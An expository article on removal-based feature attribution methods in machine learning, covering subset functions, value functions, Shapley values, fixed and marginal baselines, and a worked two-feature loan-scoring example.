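# Explaining Models by Removing Features: What Counts as an Absent Feature

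## What it means to remove a feature from a model

Removal-based explanation methods are ways to find out which inputs a machine-learning model relies on. Here, a model is a function f that takes a fixed list of inputs, called features, and returns a prediction. A feature might be an applicant's income in a credit model, a pixel in an image classifier, or a word in a text classifier. The methods remove one or more features, measure how the output changes, and score each feature by the change. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) identifies 26 existing methods that work this way, including several of the most widely used explanation tools in machine learning.

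People want tools for explaining models because they cannot read each feature's contribution directly off a modern model. In a linear model, f(x) = b0 + b1·x1 + b2·x2 + ..., the product b1·x1 is a reasonable measure of what feature 1 contributed to one prediction. Tree ensembles and neural networks perform too many operations for anyone to measure contributions from their parameters this way. Regulators have also started to expect reasons for decisions made with models. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, cite the European Union's data protection regulation and the notices that American lenders must send to applicants they turn down.

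Chen and colleagues point out that even the linear case assumes a value for the absent feature. The product b1·x1 is the difference between the actual prediction and the prediction at x1 = 0, so it treats zero as the value feature 1 would otherwise have had. A different comparison value would give a different contribution for the same model and applicant.

Covert and colleagues trace the reasoning behind removal to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which an investigator looks for the cause of an event by comparing two situations that are alike in every circumstance but one. The method requires a situation from which that circumstance really is absent. A cook can create one by leaving the salt out of a soup, but a trained model with ten inputs needs ten values before it will return anything. "The prediction without income" is therefore no more defined than x + y without a value for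 y. Lundberg and Lee (2017) wrote in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, which introduced the SHAP method, that "most models cannot handle arbitrary patterns of missing input values".

Removing a feature requires a removal rule, a convention that defines the model's output when only some of its features are available. The rule might replace the missing feature with a fixed value, or average the output over many values drawn from data, with or without conditioning on the remaining features. It might also require training a new model without the feature. These rules give different results, sometimes very different.

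### Kept features, removed features and subset functions

Let D be the full set of features and d their number. An explanation method picks a subset S of D to keep at the values observed for a case x, and removes the rest. The original model supplies only f(x), a prediction that uses all the features, so the method needs a function F(x, S) that returns a prediction for any x and any S.

Covert and colleagues put two requirements on F. First, F must not depend on the values of the removed features, so F(x, S) = F(x′, S) whenever two cases x and x′ have the same values on every feature in S. They call any F that satisfies this requirement a subset function. Second, when no features are removed, F must return the model's own output, so F(x, D) = f(x) for every x. A subset function that also meets this second requirement is a subset extension of f.

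Some well-known methods fail the first requirement. Two methods for images, Meaningful Perturbations and Extremal Perturbations, remove a region of a picture by blurring it. Blurring destroys fine detail, but a large object such as a mountain can remain visible, so the output still depends on the removed pixels. LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model around it, fails on tabular data. To remove a discrete feature, LIME draws a replacement from the values *other than* the observed one. Suppose two people differ only in a yes-or-no feature. When LIME removes that feature, the person with "yes" gets "no" and the person with "no" gets "yes", so the two can still receive different outputs. Covert and colleagues conclude that neither approach fully removes the feature.

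The second requirement is weak because it fixes F only when S is the full set, which is one of 2^d possible choices. With twenty features, that is one choice in more than a million. For example, a researcher who retrains a separate model for every subset of features technically has a subset extension of the model that uses them all, even though none of the predictions from smaller subsets come from that model. Together, the two requirements exclude a few doubtful practices but allow very many legitimate removal rules, and the definitions give no basis for choosing among them.

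### The three choices behind a method

A removal rule is not yet an explanation. Covert and colleagues specify a removal-based method by three choices:

1. how the method removes features, which fixes F;
2. which behaviour of the model it measures, which turns F into one number for every set S;
3. how it summarises those numbers, since there are 2^d of them and nobody can read them all.

Any option for one choice can be combined with any option for the others. In their experiments, Covert and colleagues built and compared more than 60 new methods by recombining the parts of existing ones.

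The second choice produces the value function, v(S), which gives the number a method assigns to each set S of kept features. The name comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide the proceeds of joint work. Chen and colleagues give the example of a company whose profit on a given day, v(S), depends on the set S of employees who turn up. In an explanation, features take the place of employees, and any of several quantities can take the place of profit.

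In the most common version, v(S) is the prediction for one case, v(S) = F(x, S). A feature then counts as influential if its presence changes the prediction, whether or not the prediction was right. A second version uses the loss on that case, v(S) = −loss(F(x, S), y), where y is the true outcome and the minus sign gives better predictions higher values. A third averages this negative loss over a dataset, which measures how much of the model's accuracy depends on each feature. The first two versions give local explanations, which cover one case, and the third gives a global explanation, which covers the model's behaviour across the data.

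A feature's influence can be measured on the model's prediction or on its loss, and the two measures can have opposite signs. Suppose that keeping an applicant's income raises the predicted chance of repayment from 0.6 to 0.9, and the applicant then defaults. Income has a positive influence of 0.3 on the prediction, but its influence measured on the loss is negative, because the model would have been less wrong without it. Some global measures ignore accuracy altogether. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) defines one in which v(S) is the variance of F across the data, so a feature matters if it makes predictions vary, even if the variation doesn't make them more accurate.

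Many published methods turn out to be neighbours that differ in a single choice. The four in this table all explain individual cases.

| Method | Removal | Behaviour | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | set to zero | prediction | leave one out |
| PredDiff | average over values that fit the kept features | prediction | leave one out |
| CXPlain | set to zero | loss on one case | leave one out |
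| SHAP, as first defined | average over values that fit the kept features | prediction | Shapley value |

Occlusion differs from PredDiff only in the removal rule and from CXPlain only in the behaviour it measures. PredDiff and SHAP differ only in the summary. Three global methods also differ only in the removal rule. The permutation test, the conditional permutation test and feature ablation (also known as LOCO, for leave-one-covariate-out) all measure how much the loss over a dataset grows when one feature is removed. The permutation test replaces the feature's values with others from the data without regard to the other features, the conditional version takes the other features into account, and feature ablation trains a new model without the feature. If the three methods rank the features of one dataset differently, the differences come from the removal rules, since everything else is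 the same.

Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) use the same three-part scheme in *GRANITE* to define when two explanations disagree. They hold the measured behaviour fixed, because local and global explanations describe different things, and count only differences that come from the removal rule or the summary as disagreement. These two sources are separate. This section covers the summary first, because readers need to know how a score is built to understand what a removal rule does to it.

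### From the value function to a score

The most direct summary is the leave-one-out score, the change in v when one feature is removed and all others are kept:

leave-one-out score of feature i = v(D) − v(D without i)

Leave-one-out takes little computation, since it needs only one evaluation of v per feature besides v(D). But its scores can be badly misleading when features are redundant. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) shows this with the logical expression "1 OR 1", whose result is 1. If either value is hidden, the result is still certain to be 1 because the other value is enough. Both leave-one-out scores are therefore zero, which wrongly implies that neither value contributed to the result.

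The opposite error occurs when features affect the output only in combination. Herbinger and colleagues use a model containing the term 3·x1·x2, where both features average zero over the data. When x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, the term contributes 3. Replacing either feature with draws from the data brings the average contribution to zero, so each feature has a leave-one-out score of 3. The two scores sum to 6, twice the term's actual contribution. Scoring each feature by what it adds on its own, v(i) − v(none), gives both features zero, because neither has an effect without the other.

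The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s for dividing the gains of a group among its members, is a compromise between such extremes. Start with no features and add them one at a time until all are present. Each feature gets credit for the change in v at the moment it joins. The credit depends on which features were already there, so repeat this for every possible order and take the average. In symbols, with s for the number of features in S:

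score of feature i = sum, over all sets S that do not contain i, of [s! (d − s − 1)! / d!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The fraction in front is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two features there are two orders, and the sum has two terms. Write v(1,2) for the value with both features kept, v(1) and v(2) for the values with one, and v(none) for the value with neither. If feature 1 joins first it changes v from v(none) to v(1). If it joins second it changes v from v(2) to v(1,2). Each order has weight one half:

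score of feature 1 = ½ [v(1) − v(none)] + ½ [v(1,2) − v(2)]

score of feature 2 = ½ [v(2) − v(none)] + ½ [v(1,2) − v(1)]

The second bracket in each line is the leave-one-out score. The first bracket is what the feature adds by itself.

For "1 OR 1", Štrumbelj and Kononenko treat an unknown value as equally likely to be 0 or 1. With both values unknown, the result is 1 with probability ¾, so v(none) = ¾. When either or both values are known, v is 1. Each feature therefore scores ½ × ¼ + ½ × 0 = ⅛. The two scores add up to ¼, the difference between v with both values known and v(none). In the example with the term 3·x1·x2, the Shapley value gives each feature half of the term, 1.5.

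The Shapley values of all features always sum to v(D) − v(none), a property game theorists call efficiency. Shapley values also have three other properties. Features that make the same difference to every set get equal scores, a feature that makes no difference to any set gets zero, and when two value functions are added, each feature's score is the sum of its scores under the two functions. Shapley proved that no other scoring method has all four properties. Leave-one-out scores have the other three but lack efficiency.

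Computing an exact Shapley value requires v for all 2^d sets, so practical methods estimate it, for instance by sampling some of the orders. Regression can also produce both Shapley values and leave-one-out scores, depending on how the sets are weighted. LIME fits an additive model, a constant plus one coefficient per kept feature, to the values v(S), with a weight on each set S. Covert and colleagues show that if only the full set and the sets with one feature missing have weight, and LIME's usual penalty on the coefficients is switched off, the coefficients are the leave-one-out scores. Another weighting, which Lundberg and Lee worked out for SHAP, gives the Shapley values.

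None of these properties determines how to choose v. Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness theorem holds for a *given* mapping from "kept or removed" to model inputs, and that mapping is the removal rule. Chen and colleagues warn against confusing properties of the scores relative to v with properties relative to the model. A feature that doesn't affect v gets a score of zero, but a feature that doesn't affect f may still affect v, depending on how v was built. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) similarly points out that the guarantees apply only after security analysts have chosen how to represent a missing feature and which background data to use. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) adds that different background data define different value functions and so different Shapley values. More sampling brings each estimate closer to the Shapley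 values for its own value function, but it doesn't reduce the difference between those values.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with an average over values that fit the kept features. Because that average is hard to compute, they simplified it in two steps. They first assumed that the features are independent, which allows averaging over values chosen without regard to the kept features. They then assumed that the model is linear, which allows a single fixed substitute, the mean. They presented these steps as approximations to one quantity, but when the assumptions fail, each step is a different removal rule with its own value function. Two people can then report "SHAP values" for the same prediction and mean different things. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, calls the value function "often the most consequential modelling choice" in explanations based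 on the Shapley value.

### A loan score with two features

A very small example is enough to make the removal rules come apart. A lender scores applicants with the model

f(x1, x2) = 10 × x1

where x1 is 1 for an applicant with a high income and 0 otherwise, and x2 is 1 for an applicant who owns a home and 0 otherwise. The lender's system passes both features to the model, but the formula makes no use of the second. Home ownership is therefore an unused feature, one whose value never changes the output, whatever the other inputs are. The applicants are distributed as follows.

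| High income (x1) | Owns a home (x2) | Share of applicants | Loan score f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

Half of the applicants have a high income and half own a home. Four in five home owners have a high income, compared with one in five of the other applicants. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that when features are independent, an average over substitutes is the same whether or not it takes the kept features into account. If the model is also linear, as this one is, substituting the mean gives the same result again. Independent features would therefore hide much of the disagreement in a model this simple, so the example uses dependent ones.

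The score to be explained is 10, given to an applicant who has a high income and owns a home, (1,1). The explanation is local and v is the prediction, so the two-feature Shapley formula needs four values of v. Two of these are easy to find. With both features kept, v(1,2) is the model's own output, 10. With only income kept, any rule that fills in home ownership and then runs f gives v(1) = 10, because f gives 10 to every applicant with a high income. Only retraining needs a separate check, because it replaces f with another model.

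The rules differ on the other two numbers. For v(2), we keep only the fact that the applicant owns a home, and the output is ten times whatever income the rule fills in. That income could be a fixed value such as 0, the average income of all applicants, or the average income of home owners. For v(none), the rule has to define the model's prediction for an applicant about whom nothing is known.

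## Absence as a fixed replacement value

The simplest removal rule puts a stock value in place of every removed feature. Whoever runs the method picks one complete input r, called the baseline, and copies the missing values from it:

v(S) = f(values of x for the features in S, values of r for the rest)

When no features are kept, v(none) = f(r), the model's prediction for the baseline, and when all are kept, v(D) = f(x), its prediction for the original input. The removed values of x never reach the model, so this method gives a subset extension of f. Computing each value of v takes one run of the model.

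For the loan applicant (1,1), the baseline supplies the two numbers that were still missing. Take (0,0), an applicant with a low income and no home. Then v(2) = f(0,1) = 0 and v(none) = f(0,0) = 0, while v(1) and v(1,2) are both 10. The Shapley formula gives

score of income = ½ (10 − 0) + ½ (10 − 0) = 10

score of home ownership = ½ (0 − 0) + ½ (10 − 10) = 0

Two other baselines give different results for the same applicant and the same model.

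| Baseline | v(none) | v(2) | v(1) | v(1,2) | Score of income | Score of home ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean (0.5, 0.5) | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0 |

In each row, the attribution scores add up to f(x) − f(r), the applicant's loan score minus the baseline's. When the baseline is an applicant who also scores 10, the difference is zero, and so is income's attribution score.

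### Zeros and grey patches in image methods

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced occlusion to test whether an image classifier was locating the object in a picture or relying on its surroundings. The researchers slid a grey square across the picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered the face of a Pomeranian, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if a ball was still visible, the classifier predicted "tennis ball".

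*Grad-CAM* (2016) used a version that stores the original score minus the masked score at each position, so each point on the map is a leave-one-out score for one patch. The paper tested square patches from 10 to 90 pixels wide and found that 35 pixels gave the best compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one.

Covert and colleagues list occlusion among the methods that set removed features to zero, although it covered part of the picture with a grey square. The two descriptions are compatible because the 2013 network received pictures with the average training image subtracted, so a zero in its input meant an average pixel, which looks roughly grey. In a system that doesn't subtract the average, zero usually means black.

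RISE also uses zeros, but it removes many regions at once. It draws random masks that keep each region with probability one half, and scores each region by the average prediction over the masks that keep it. Only the relative sizes of these scores are meaningful, because they are averages rather than differences. In the loan example with baseline (0,0), income would score 10 and home ownership 5, because half of the masks that keep home ownership also keep income.

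LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, works on images as follows:

1. Divide the picture into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels.
2. Choose a random set of superpixels to keep and grey out the others.
3. Run the classifier on the altered picture and record the probability of the class of interest.
4. Repeat many times, giving each altered picture a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
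5. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from which superpixels were kept. Its coefficients are the scores.

To keep the explanation short, Ribeiro and colleagues first select a limited number of superpixels, ten in their image example, and fit the final coefficients only to those. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) ran LIME with its default settings of 50 superpixels and 1,000 altered pictures. Fifty superpixels allow more than 10^15 different sets, so the regression uses a very small sample of them. The pictures with grey holes also differ from the photographs the classifier was trained on, and this difference can cause further errors.

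### Compared with what?

If a feature of x already has its baseline value, removing it leaves the input unchanged. Adding it to any set S therefore doesn't change v, and its leave-one-out score and Shapley value are both zero, however strongly the model depends on the feature.

In images of handwritten digits drawn in white on black, a 4 with an open top differs from a 9 mainly in a strip of black pixels where the 9 has a white stroke. A classifier has to use that gap to tell the two digits apart, yet with a black baseline every pixel in the gap scores zero. A white baseline would give the gap a score, but the strokes would then score zero. Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020), in *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, point out that yes-or-no features have the same problem, because with a baseline of zeros the absence of something can never contribute to a prediction.

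A score from this rule is therefore always a comparison with a baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* summarises the choice of baseline as the question "Compared to what?" In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), researchers explained one network's predictions for the Lorenz-63 system, a small set of equations with chaotic behaviour. When they changed only the baseline state, the importance scores changed, and they considered neither set of scores wrong. A variable can look important simply because its value is far from the baseline.

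In a linear model, each feature's score is its coefficient times the difference between its observed value and its baseline value. With a baseline of zero, the scores can depend on how the data are coded. Chen and colleagues use a linear model with height, weight and gender as features. Suppose the output of such a model is 20 higher for a man than for a woman of the same height and weight. If men are coded as 1 and women as 0, gender gets a score of 20 for a man and 0 for a woman. If the coding is reversed, the coefficient becomes −20 and the scores become 0 for the man and −20 for the woman, although the model's predictions are the same. With a mean baseline, and equal numbers of men and women, the scores are 10 and −10 under either coding.

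### Baseline Shapley and its axioms

Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, gave the name Baseline Shapley to the combination of a fixed baseline with the Shapley value. They wanted guarantees that relate the scores to the model f itself, because Shapley's own theorem relates them only to v. Baseline Shapley satisfies these axioms:

- **Dummy:** an unused feature scores zero.
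- **Linearity:** if a model is a weighted sum of two models, each feature's score is the same weighted sum of its scores under the two.
- **Affine scale invariance:** changing a feature's units or zero point leaves the scores alone, provided the model and the baseline are converted too.
- **Demand monotonicity:** if the output never falls when a feature rises, then raising that feature in the case being explained never lowers its score.
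- **Symmetry:** two features that are interchangeable in the model, and have equal values in both the case and the baseline, get equal scores.

The dummy axiom holds because adding a feature to S changes only that feature's value in the input to f, so adding a feature that f doesn't use leaves the output unchanged. Home ownership therefore scores zero in every row of the loan table. Sundararajan and Najmi also trained a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten features, and Baseline Shapley gave zero to the other seven. Scale invariance doesn't prevent the gender problem, because recoding the feature while keeping "zero" as the baseline changes the baseline from a woman to a man.

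Baseline Shapley is the only method that satisfies all five axioms, subject to some minor technical conditions. The proof turns model explanation into cost sharing, the economics problem of splitting a bill among the users of a service. Scale invariance lets the proof shift and flip every feature so that the baseline is zero and the case being explained has no negative values. Linearity then lets it write the model as the difference of two models whose outputs never decrease as a feature increases. Each of those is a cost-sharing problem, and economists had already proved that only one way of splitting the bill satisfies the axioms.

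The theorem treats the baseline r as given and determines how to divide f(x) − f(r) among the features. All three rows of the loan table satisfy it.

Even with r fixed, the scores depend on the choice of axioms. If proportionality replaces demand monotonicity, the only method left is integrated gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a straight line from the baseline to the case. Proportionality requires that when a model depends only on the sum of its features and the baseline is zero, the scores are proportional to the feature values. For f = (x1 + x2)³, a baseline of (0,0) and the case (5,1), Baseline Shapley splits the output of 216 into 170 and 46, while integrated gradients splits it into 180 and 36. Sundararajan and Najmi find the integrated gradients split a bit more principled, but the method needs a differentiable model, so it doesn't work on tree ensembles.

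They also see a use for the zero scores that cause trouble in digit images. Someone refused a loan can change some features, such as education, but not others, such as age. If the baseline has the applicant's own age, age scores zero and the whole gap in the model's output is attributed to features the applicant could change. But readers have to know the baseline to understand the scores.

### Replacements that still depend on the removed value

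Blurring and LIME's rule for tabular data do not fully remove a feature because both derive the replacement from the value it replaces. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017) defines three ways to delete a region of an image: fill it with a constant, add noise, or blur it. Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and the pixels around it. A wider blur removes more, and *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks* (2022) notes that a very wide one leaves something close to a single colour. That colour is still an average of the image's own pixels. The paper also describes a trade-off between removing information and introducing artifacts.

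LIME's image software can also retain information about the features it removes. The 2016 paper describes grey superpixels, but according to *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021), the code by default fills each removed superpixel with that superpixel's own mean colour. A patch of plain blue sky is replaced by the same blue, so removing it cannot change the output. Users can choose a fixed colour instead, and *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) illustrates this option with black.

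A fixed colour doesn't always work as a replacement. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) tried eight fills on a picture of a band-aid, including black, the superpixel's own mean, the mean of the whole image and the mean of the neighbouring superpixels. LIME didn't rank the band-aid as the most important superpixel with any of the eight. According to the paper, such failures can happen because the fill resembles the original colour or because the outline of the filled patch reveals what was there. The outline problem affects any flat fill, though a single picture can't show how often it matters.

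LIME's tabular rule treats numbers much like categories. By default, it moves to a different quantile range and draws a value there. In the loan example, the rule always replaces a high income with a low one and a low income with a high one. When only home ownership is kept, a home owner with a high income gets f(0,1) = 0, and one with a low income gets f(1,1) = 10. The rule in effect uses each person's opposite as their baseline. A feature therefore can't score zero because it is already at its baseline value, but any two applicants who differ are compared with different baselines.

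### Ways to choose a baseline

Izzo and colleagues choose a baseline based on the decision that people make with a prediction. If a lender approves loans above some cut-off, they suggest a neutral baseline, as they call it, whose prediction equals that cut-off. The scores then explain how far the applicant's prediction is from the cut-off. With a cut-off of 8 in the loan example, the neutral income value is 0.8 and the applicant's income scores 2.

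A model with many features has many inputs on the boundary, so the method narrows the search with a single number p between 0 and 1. It uses the p-th quantile in the data for each feature that raises the output and the (1 − p)-th quantile for each feature that lowers it, then increases p until the prediction reaches the cut-off. For a network with one layer and continuous features, such a p provably exists. For deeper networks, the method repeats the search backwards through the layers, and the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers.

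They tested the neutral baseline on 100 synthetic datasets and on data about credit card defaults. It was the only baseline for which removing features steadily moved the classifier's predicted probability to 0.5 on all the data. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, since they had chosen the baseline to have a prediction of 0.5. In a second test, they replaced the top-ranked features with their averages, retrained the model and measured how much worse it became. The neutral baseline did best on the credit data, but averaging over baselines drawn from the data did best on the synthetic datasets.

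*Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) proposes learning the baseline from the model, by looking for values that describe the model's behaviour without spurious effects. For example, the product x1·x2 is one joint effect of two features when measured from (0,0), but it also seems to contain a separate effect for each feature when measured from (0.5, 0.5). The researchers checked their learned values on generated functions whose correct baselines they knew. They counted a baseline as correct if it gave the simplest description of the function, which may not be the comparison a loan applicant cares about.

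Xu, Chau and Burden (2025), in *From Abstract to Actionable*, suggest a more practical approach based on how estate agents value houses. They use a real, similar row of data as the baseline. In one example, a house is 430 square feet smaller than a comparable home, which lowers its predicted price by $27,000. They then convert the scores for floor area into dollars per square foot over 500 pairs of homes in King County, Washington.

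| Baseline | Mean, dollars per square foot | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 95 | 250 |
| Mean of each feature | 149 | 214 |
| Comparable home | 189 | 139 |
| Random home | 191 | 135 |

A zero baseline compares each house with one that has no floor area, and it gives the lowest and least stable figure. The steadier figures seem to come from comparing two real homes directly rather than from choosing a similar one, because homes picked at random did about as well as comparable ones. In another test, however, scores more often had the expected direction when the two homes were more alike. Xu and colleagues add that unusual cases may have no good match.

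Lu (2025), in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, found that replacement words, whether drawn at random or generated to fit the sentence, can themselves influence the prediction. A classifier gave "plot is fun but vague" a 0.71 probability of being negative, and 0.82 when "script" replaced "plot". Lu's remedy gives more weight to replacements that carry little information about the label. On five text datasets, the weighted versions consistently beat the unweighted ones on tests of whether the top-ranked words drive the prediction.

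Other work tries to make the choice of replacement value matter less. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compared black, mean-colour and blurred baselines on 500 ImageNet pictures, using a test called DiffID, where higher scores are better. Ordinary integrated gradients scored 0.16 with the black baseline, 0.27 with mean colour and 0.30 with blur. The paper's new method, which restores the picture from coarse structure to fine detail, scored between 0.31 and 0.35 with all three. These scores need some caution, because *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that which method scores best can depend on the baseline used inside such tests.

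Even a good test result may not show which baseline to use. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) explains models of physical systems, in which a feature is a region of a field such as a fluid's. A region's score measures its contribution compared with the region being absent if the baseline is zero, or the effect of departing from the field's mean if the baseline is that mean. On two physical problems, the baselines did about equally well on tests of faithfulness to the model, even though the resulting maps need not be correlated. The paper recommends reporting the baseline with every explanation.

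When no single baseline stands out, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest averaging the scores from several. *FRInGe* (2026) describes a version of this for integrated gradients, called Expected Gradients, which usually draws its baselines from the data. In the loan example, averaging the scores from (0,0) and (1,1) gives income 5 and home ownership 0, the same as the mean baseline. The two methods agree here because the model is linear. If the model were x1·x2, the average prediction over the two baselines would be 0.5, while the prediction at their mean would be 0.25. The applicant's scores would then add up to 0.5 if averaged over the two baselines and 0.75 if computed from the mean baseline.

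## Absence as an average over the data, ignoring the other features

When the baselines are rows of real data, averaging over them gives a removal rule of its own, marginal removal. The rule keeps the features in S at their observed values, copies the removed values from a randomly drawn row, and averages the model's output over the draws:

v(S) = E[f(values of x for the features in S, values of X for the rest)]

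Here X is a random row of the data and E is the average over rows. The replacement values all come from the same row, so they fit one another. But the row is drawn without regard to the kept values, so the replacements may not fit those, and some of the resulting inputs may be unlike any real case. Like a fixed baseline, marginal removal gives a subset extension of f. When no features are kept, v(none) is the model's average prediction over the data.

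For the loan applicant (1,1), v(none) is the average loan score of all applicants. Half of them have a high income, so v(none) = 5. For v(2), we keep the applicant's home ownership fixed and sample an income from all applicants, whether or not they own homes. Half of those incomes are high, so v(2) is also 5. As before, v(1) and v(1,2) are both 10.

score of income = ½ (10 − 5) + ½ (10 − 5) = 5

score of home ownership = ½ (5 − 5) + ½ (10 − 10) = 0

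Home ownership is a good predictor of a person's income in these data, but it scores zero because the rule draws incomes without regard to who owns a home.

### How KernelSHAP computes the average

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced along with SHAP, can apply this rule to any model because it needs only the model's outputs. The user supplies a background dataset, a table of rows that stands in for X. The method then works as follows:

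1. Choose many sets S of features to keep.
2. For each S, make one copy of x per background row, and overwrite the removed features in each copy with that row's values.
3. Run the model on the copies and average the outputs. The average is the estimate of v(S).
4. Fit an additive model to the values v(S), as LIME does. The coefficients are the scores.

The fit gives each set a weight that depends on its size. If S has s of the d features, and C is the number of sets of that size, Lundberg and Lee give it the weight

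(d − 1) / [C × s × (d − s)]

With four features, a set of one or three has weight 0.25 and a set of two has weight 0.125. For the empty set and the full set, the formula divides by zero, so the weight is infinite. These infinite weights force the constant to equal v(none) and the scores to add up to f(x) − v(none). In the loan example, a constant of 5 with scores of 5 and 0 fits all four values of v exactly.

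The background rows are usually a sample, and the sample affects the result. Suppose a lender draws 100 applicants at random as the background. About 50 will have a high income, give or take 5, so income's score will typically be between 4.5 and 5.5. Home ownership will score exactly zero with any sample. Chen and colleagues advise choosing rows at random when the background can be large. For a small background, they suggest k-means clustering, which groups similar rows, so that the few rows cover the data.

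### An average of baseline scores

Each background row b is also a possible fixed baseline, with its own value function. Step 3 averages those value functions, and Shapley values have the property that scores add up when value functions do. The scores from marginal removal are therefore the average of the Baseline Shapley scores over the background rows. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, prove this and use it to build DeepSHAP, a fast approximate method for neural networks and chains of models. The loan example confirms it:

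| Background row | Share of applicants | Score of income | Score of home ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.1 | 10 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 0.4 | 10 | 0 |
| Average | | 5 | 0 |

Sundararajan and Najmi call this combination Random Baseline Shapley. They note that it satisfies the same dummy, linearity and demand monotonicity axioms as Baseline Shapley, because averaging preserves them.

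Averaging also eases the problem of features that already have their baseline value. Chen and colleagues (2021) explained a classifier of small photographs twice, once with an all-black baseline and once with 1,000 random training images. With the black baseline, dark pixels got very little of the total score because they always matched it, even where they seemed to matter to the picture. With the random images, they got a large share because they matched only some of those images.

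For a linear model the average has a simple form. Removing feature i replaces its value with its mean, on average, and the effect is the same whichever other features are present:

score of feature i = coefficient of i × (value of i − mean of i)

Income scores 10 × (1 − 0.5) = 5 and home ownership scores 0 × (1 − 0.5) = 0, as before.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, used this formula as the correct answer in a test of Shapley software. They picked four features at random from a dataset of smartphone motion recordings, trained a linear model to predict one from the other three, and repeated this 1,000 times. They compared KernelSHAP's scores with those of a program that averages over values consistent with the kept features, and concluded that marginal removal did better. Their choice of correct answer largely guaranteed that result,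 because the formula is what marginal removal gives for a linear model, so KernelSHAP's scores could differ from it only through estimation error.

### Two relatives that break more dependencies

Two other rules also average over random values without regard to the kept features, but they draw each removed feature separately instead of copying the removed values from one row. Quantitative Input Influence (QII), which Datta, Sen and Zick published in 2016, draws each feature from its own distribution in the data. IME, from Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 2010 paper, draws each one uniformly over its range. In "1 OR 1", for example, they treat an unknown value as equally likely to be 0 or 1.

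| Rule | Each feature's own distribution | Links among removed features | Links between kept and removed features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal removal | preserved | preserved | broken |
| QII | preserved | broken | broken |
| IME, 2010 version | lost | broken | broken |

Chen and colleagues suggest that marginal removal may be more common because it makes a milder assumption. It treats the kept features as independent of the removed ones, while the other two rules treat all features as independent.

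In the loan example, all three rules give the same scores because the model uses only one feature and high and low incomes are equally common. If only one applicant in ten had a high income, v(none) would be 1 under marginal removal and QII but still 5 under uniform draws. Income would then score 9 under the first two rules and 5 under the third.

Marginal removal and QII can give different results only when features interact in the model. Sundararajan and Najmi use the example f = x1·x2, with data in which both features are 1 half of the time and both are 0 the other half. When both features are removed, marginal removal draws whole rows from the data, which gives an average output of 0.5. QII draws each feature separately, which produces the pair (1,1) only a quarter of the time, so the average is 0.25. For the case (1,1), each feature therefore scores 0.25 under marginal removal and 0.375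 under QII. The two rules can disagree only when at least two features are removed, so their leave-one-out scores are always the same.

The SHAP software includes a version of IME called SamplingExplainer. According to the SHAP documentation, it takes replacement values from a background dataset rather than drawing them uniformly.

### Why people call it "interventional"

Lundberg and Lee presented marginal removal as an approximation that holds when features are independent. Janzing and colleagues argue that it needs no such assumption, because it is exactly the average effect of setting some of the model's inputs by hand. (They add that the QII paper already contained the main ideas.)

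Their derivation uses the do-operator, a notation from Judea Pearl's work on causality. E[Y | X1 = x1] is the average of Y among the cases in which X1 equals x1. E[Y | do(X1 = x1)] is the average of Y if someone sets X1 to x1 in every case. The two can differ when X1 is correlated with other causes of Y, because selecting cases by X1 also changes the mix of those causes, while setting X1 leaves them as they were.

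The first step is to distinguish the applicant's real features, such as the income this person earns, from the program's inputs, such as the number in the income field, although the two normally match. The program computes its output Y from its inputs, so the inputs cause the output. The derivation uses no other causal fact, so it doesn't require knowing how income and home ownership affect each other.

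Now suppose someone overwrites the fields in S with the values of x for every applicant. Those fields no longer depend on the applicant's real features. The other fields still do, so their values occur together just as often as they do in the data. The program then returns f with the values of x in S and each applicant's own values elsewhere, and the average over applicants is

E[Y | do(inputs in S = values of x)] = E[f(values of x for the features in S, values of X for the rest)]

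The right-hand side is v(S) under marginal removal. The equation also gives a reason to take all the removed values from a single row. Overwriting some fields leaves the dependencies among the others intact, but drawing each removed value separately, as QII does, would break them.

In the loan example, the lender would enter "owns a home" for every applicant and leave each applicant's income unchanged. Half of the applicants would still have a high income, so the average score would be 5. This differs from looking up only the applicants who really own homes, because more of them have high incomes.

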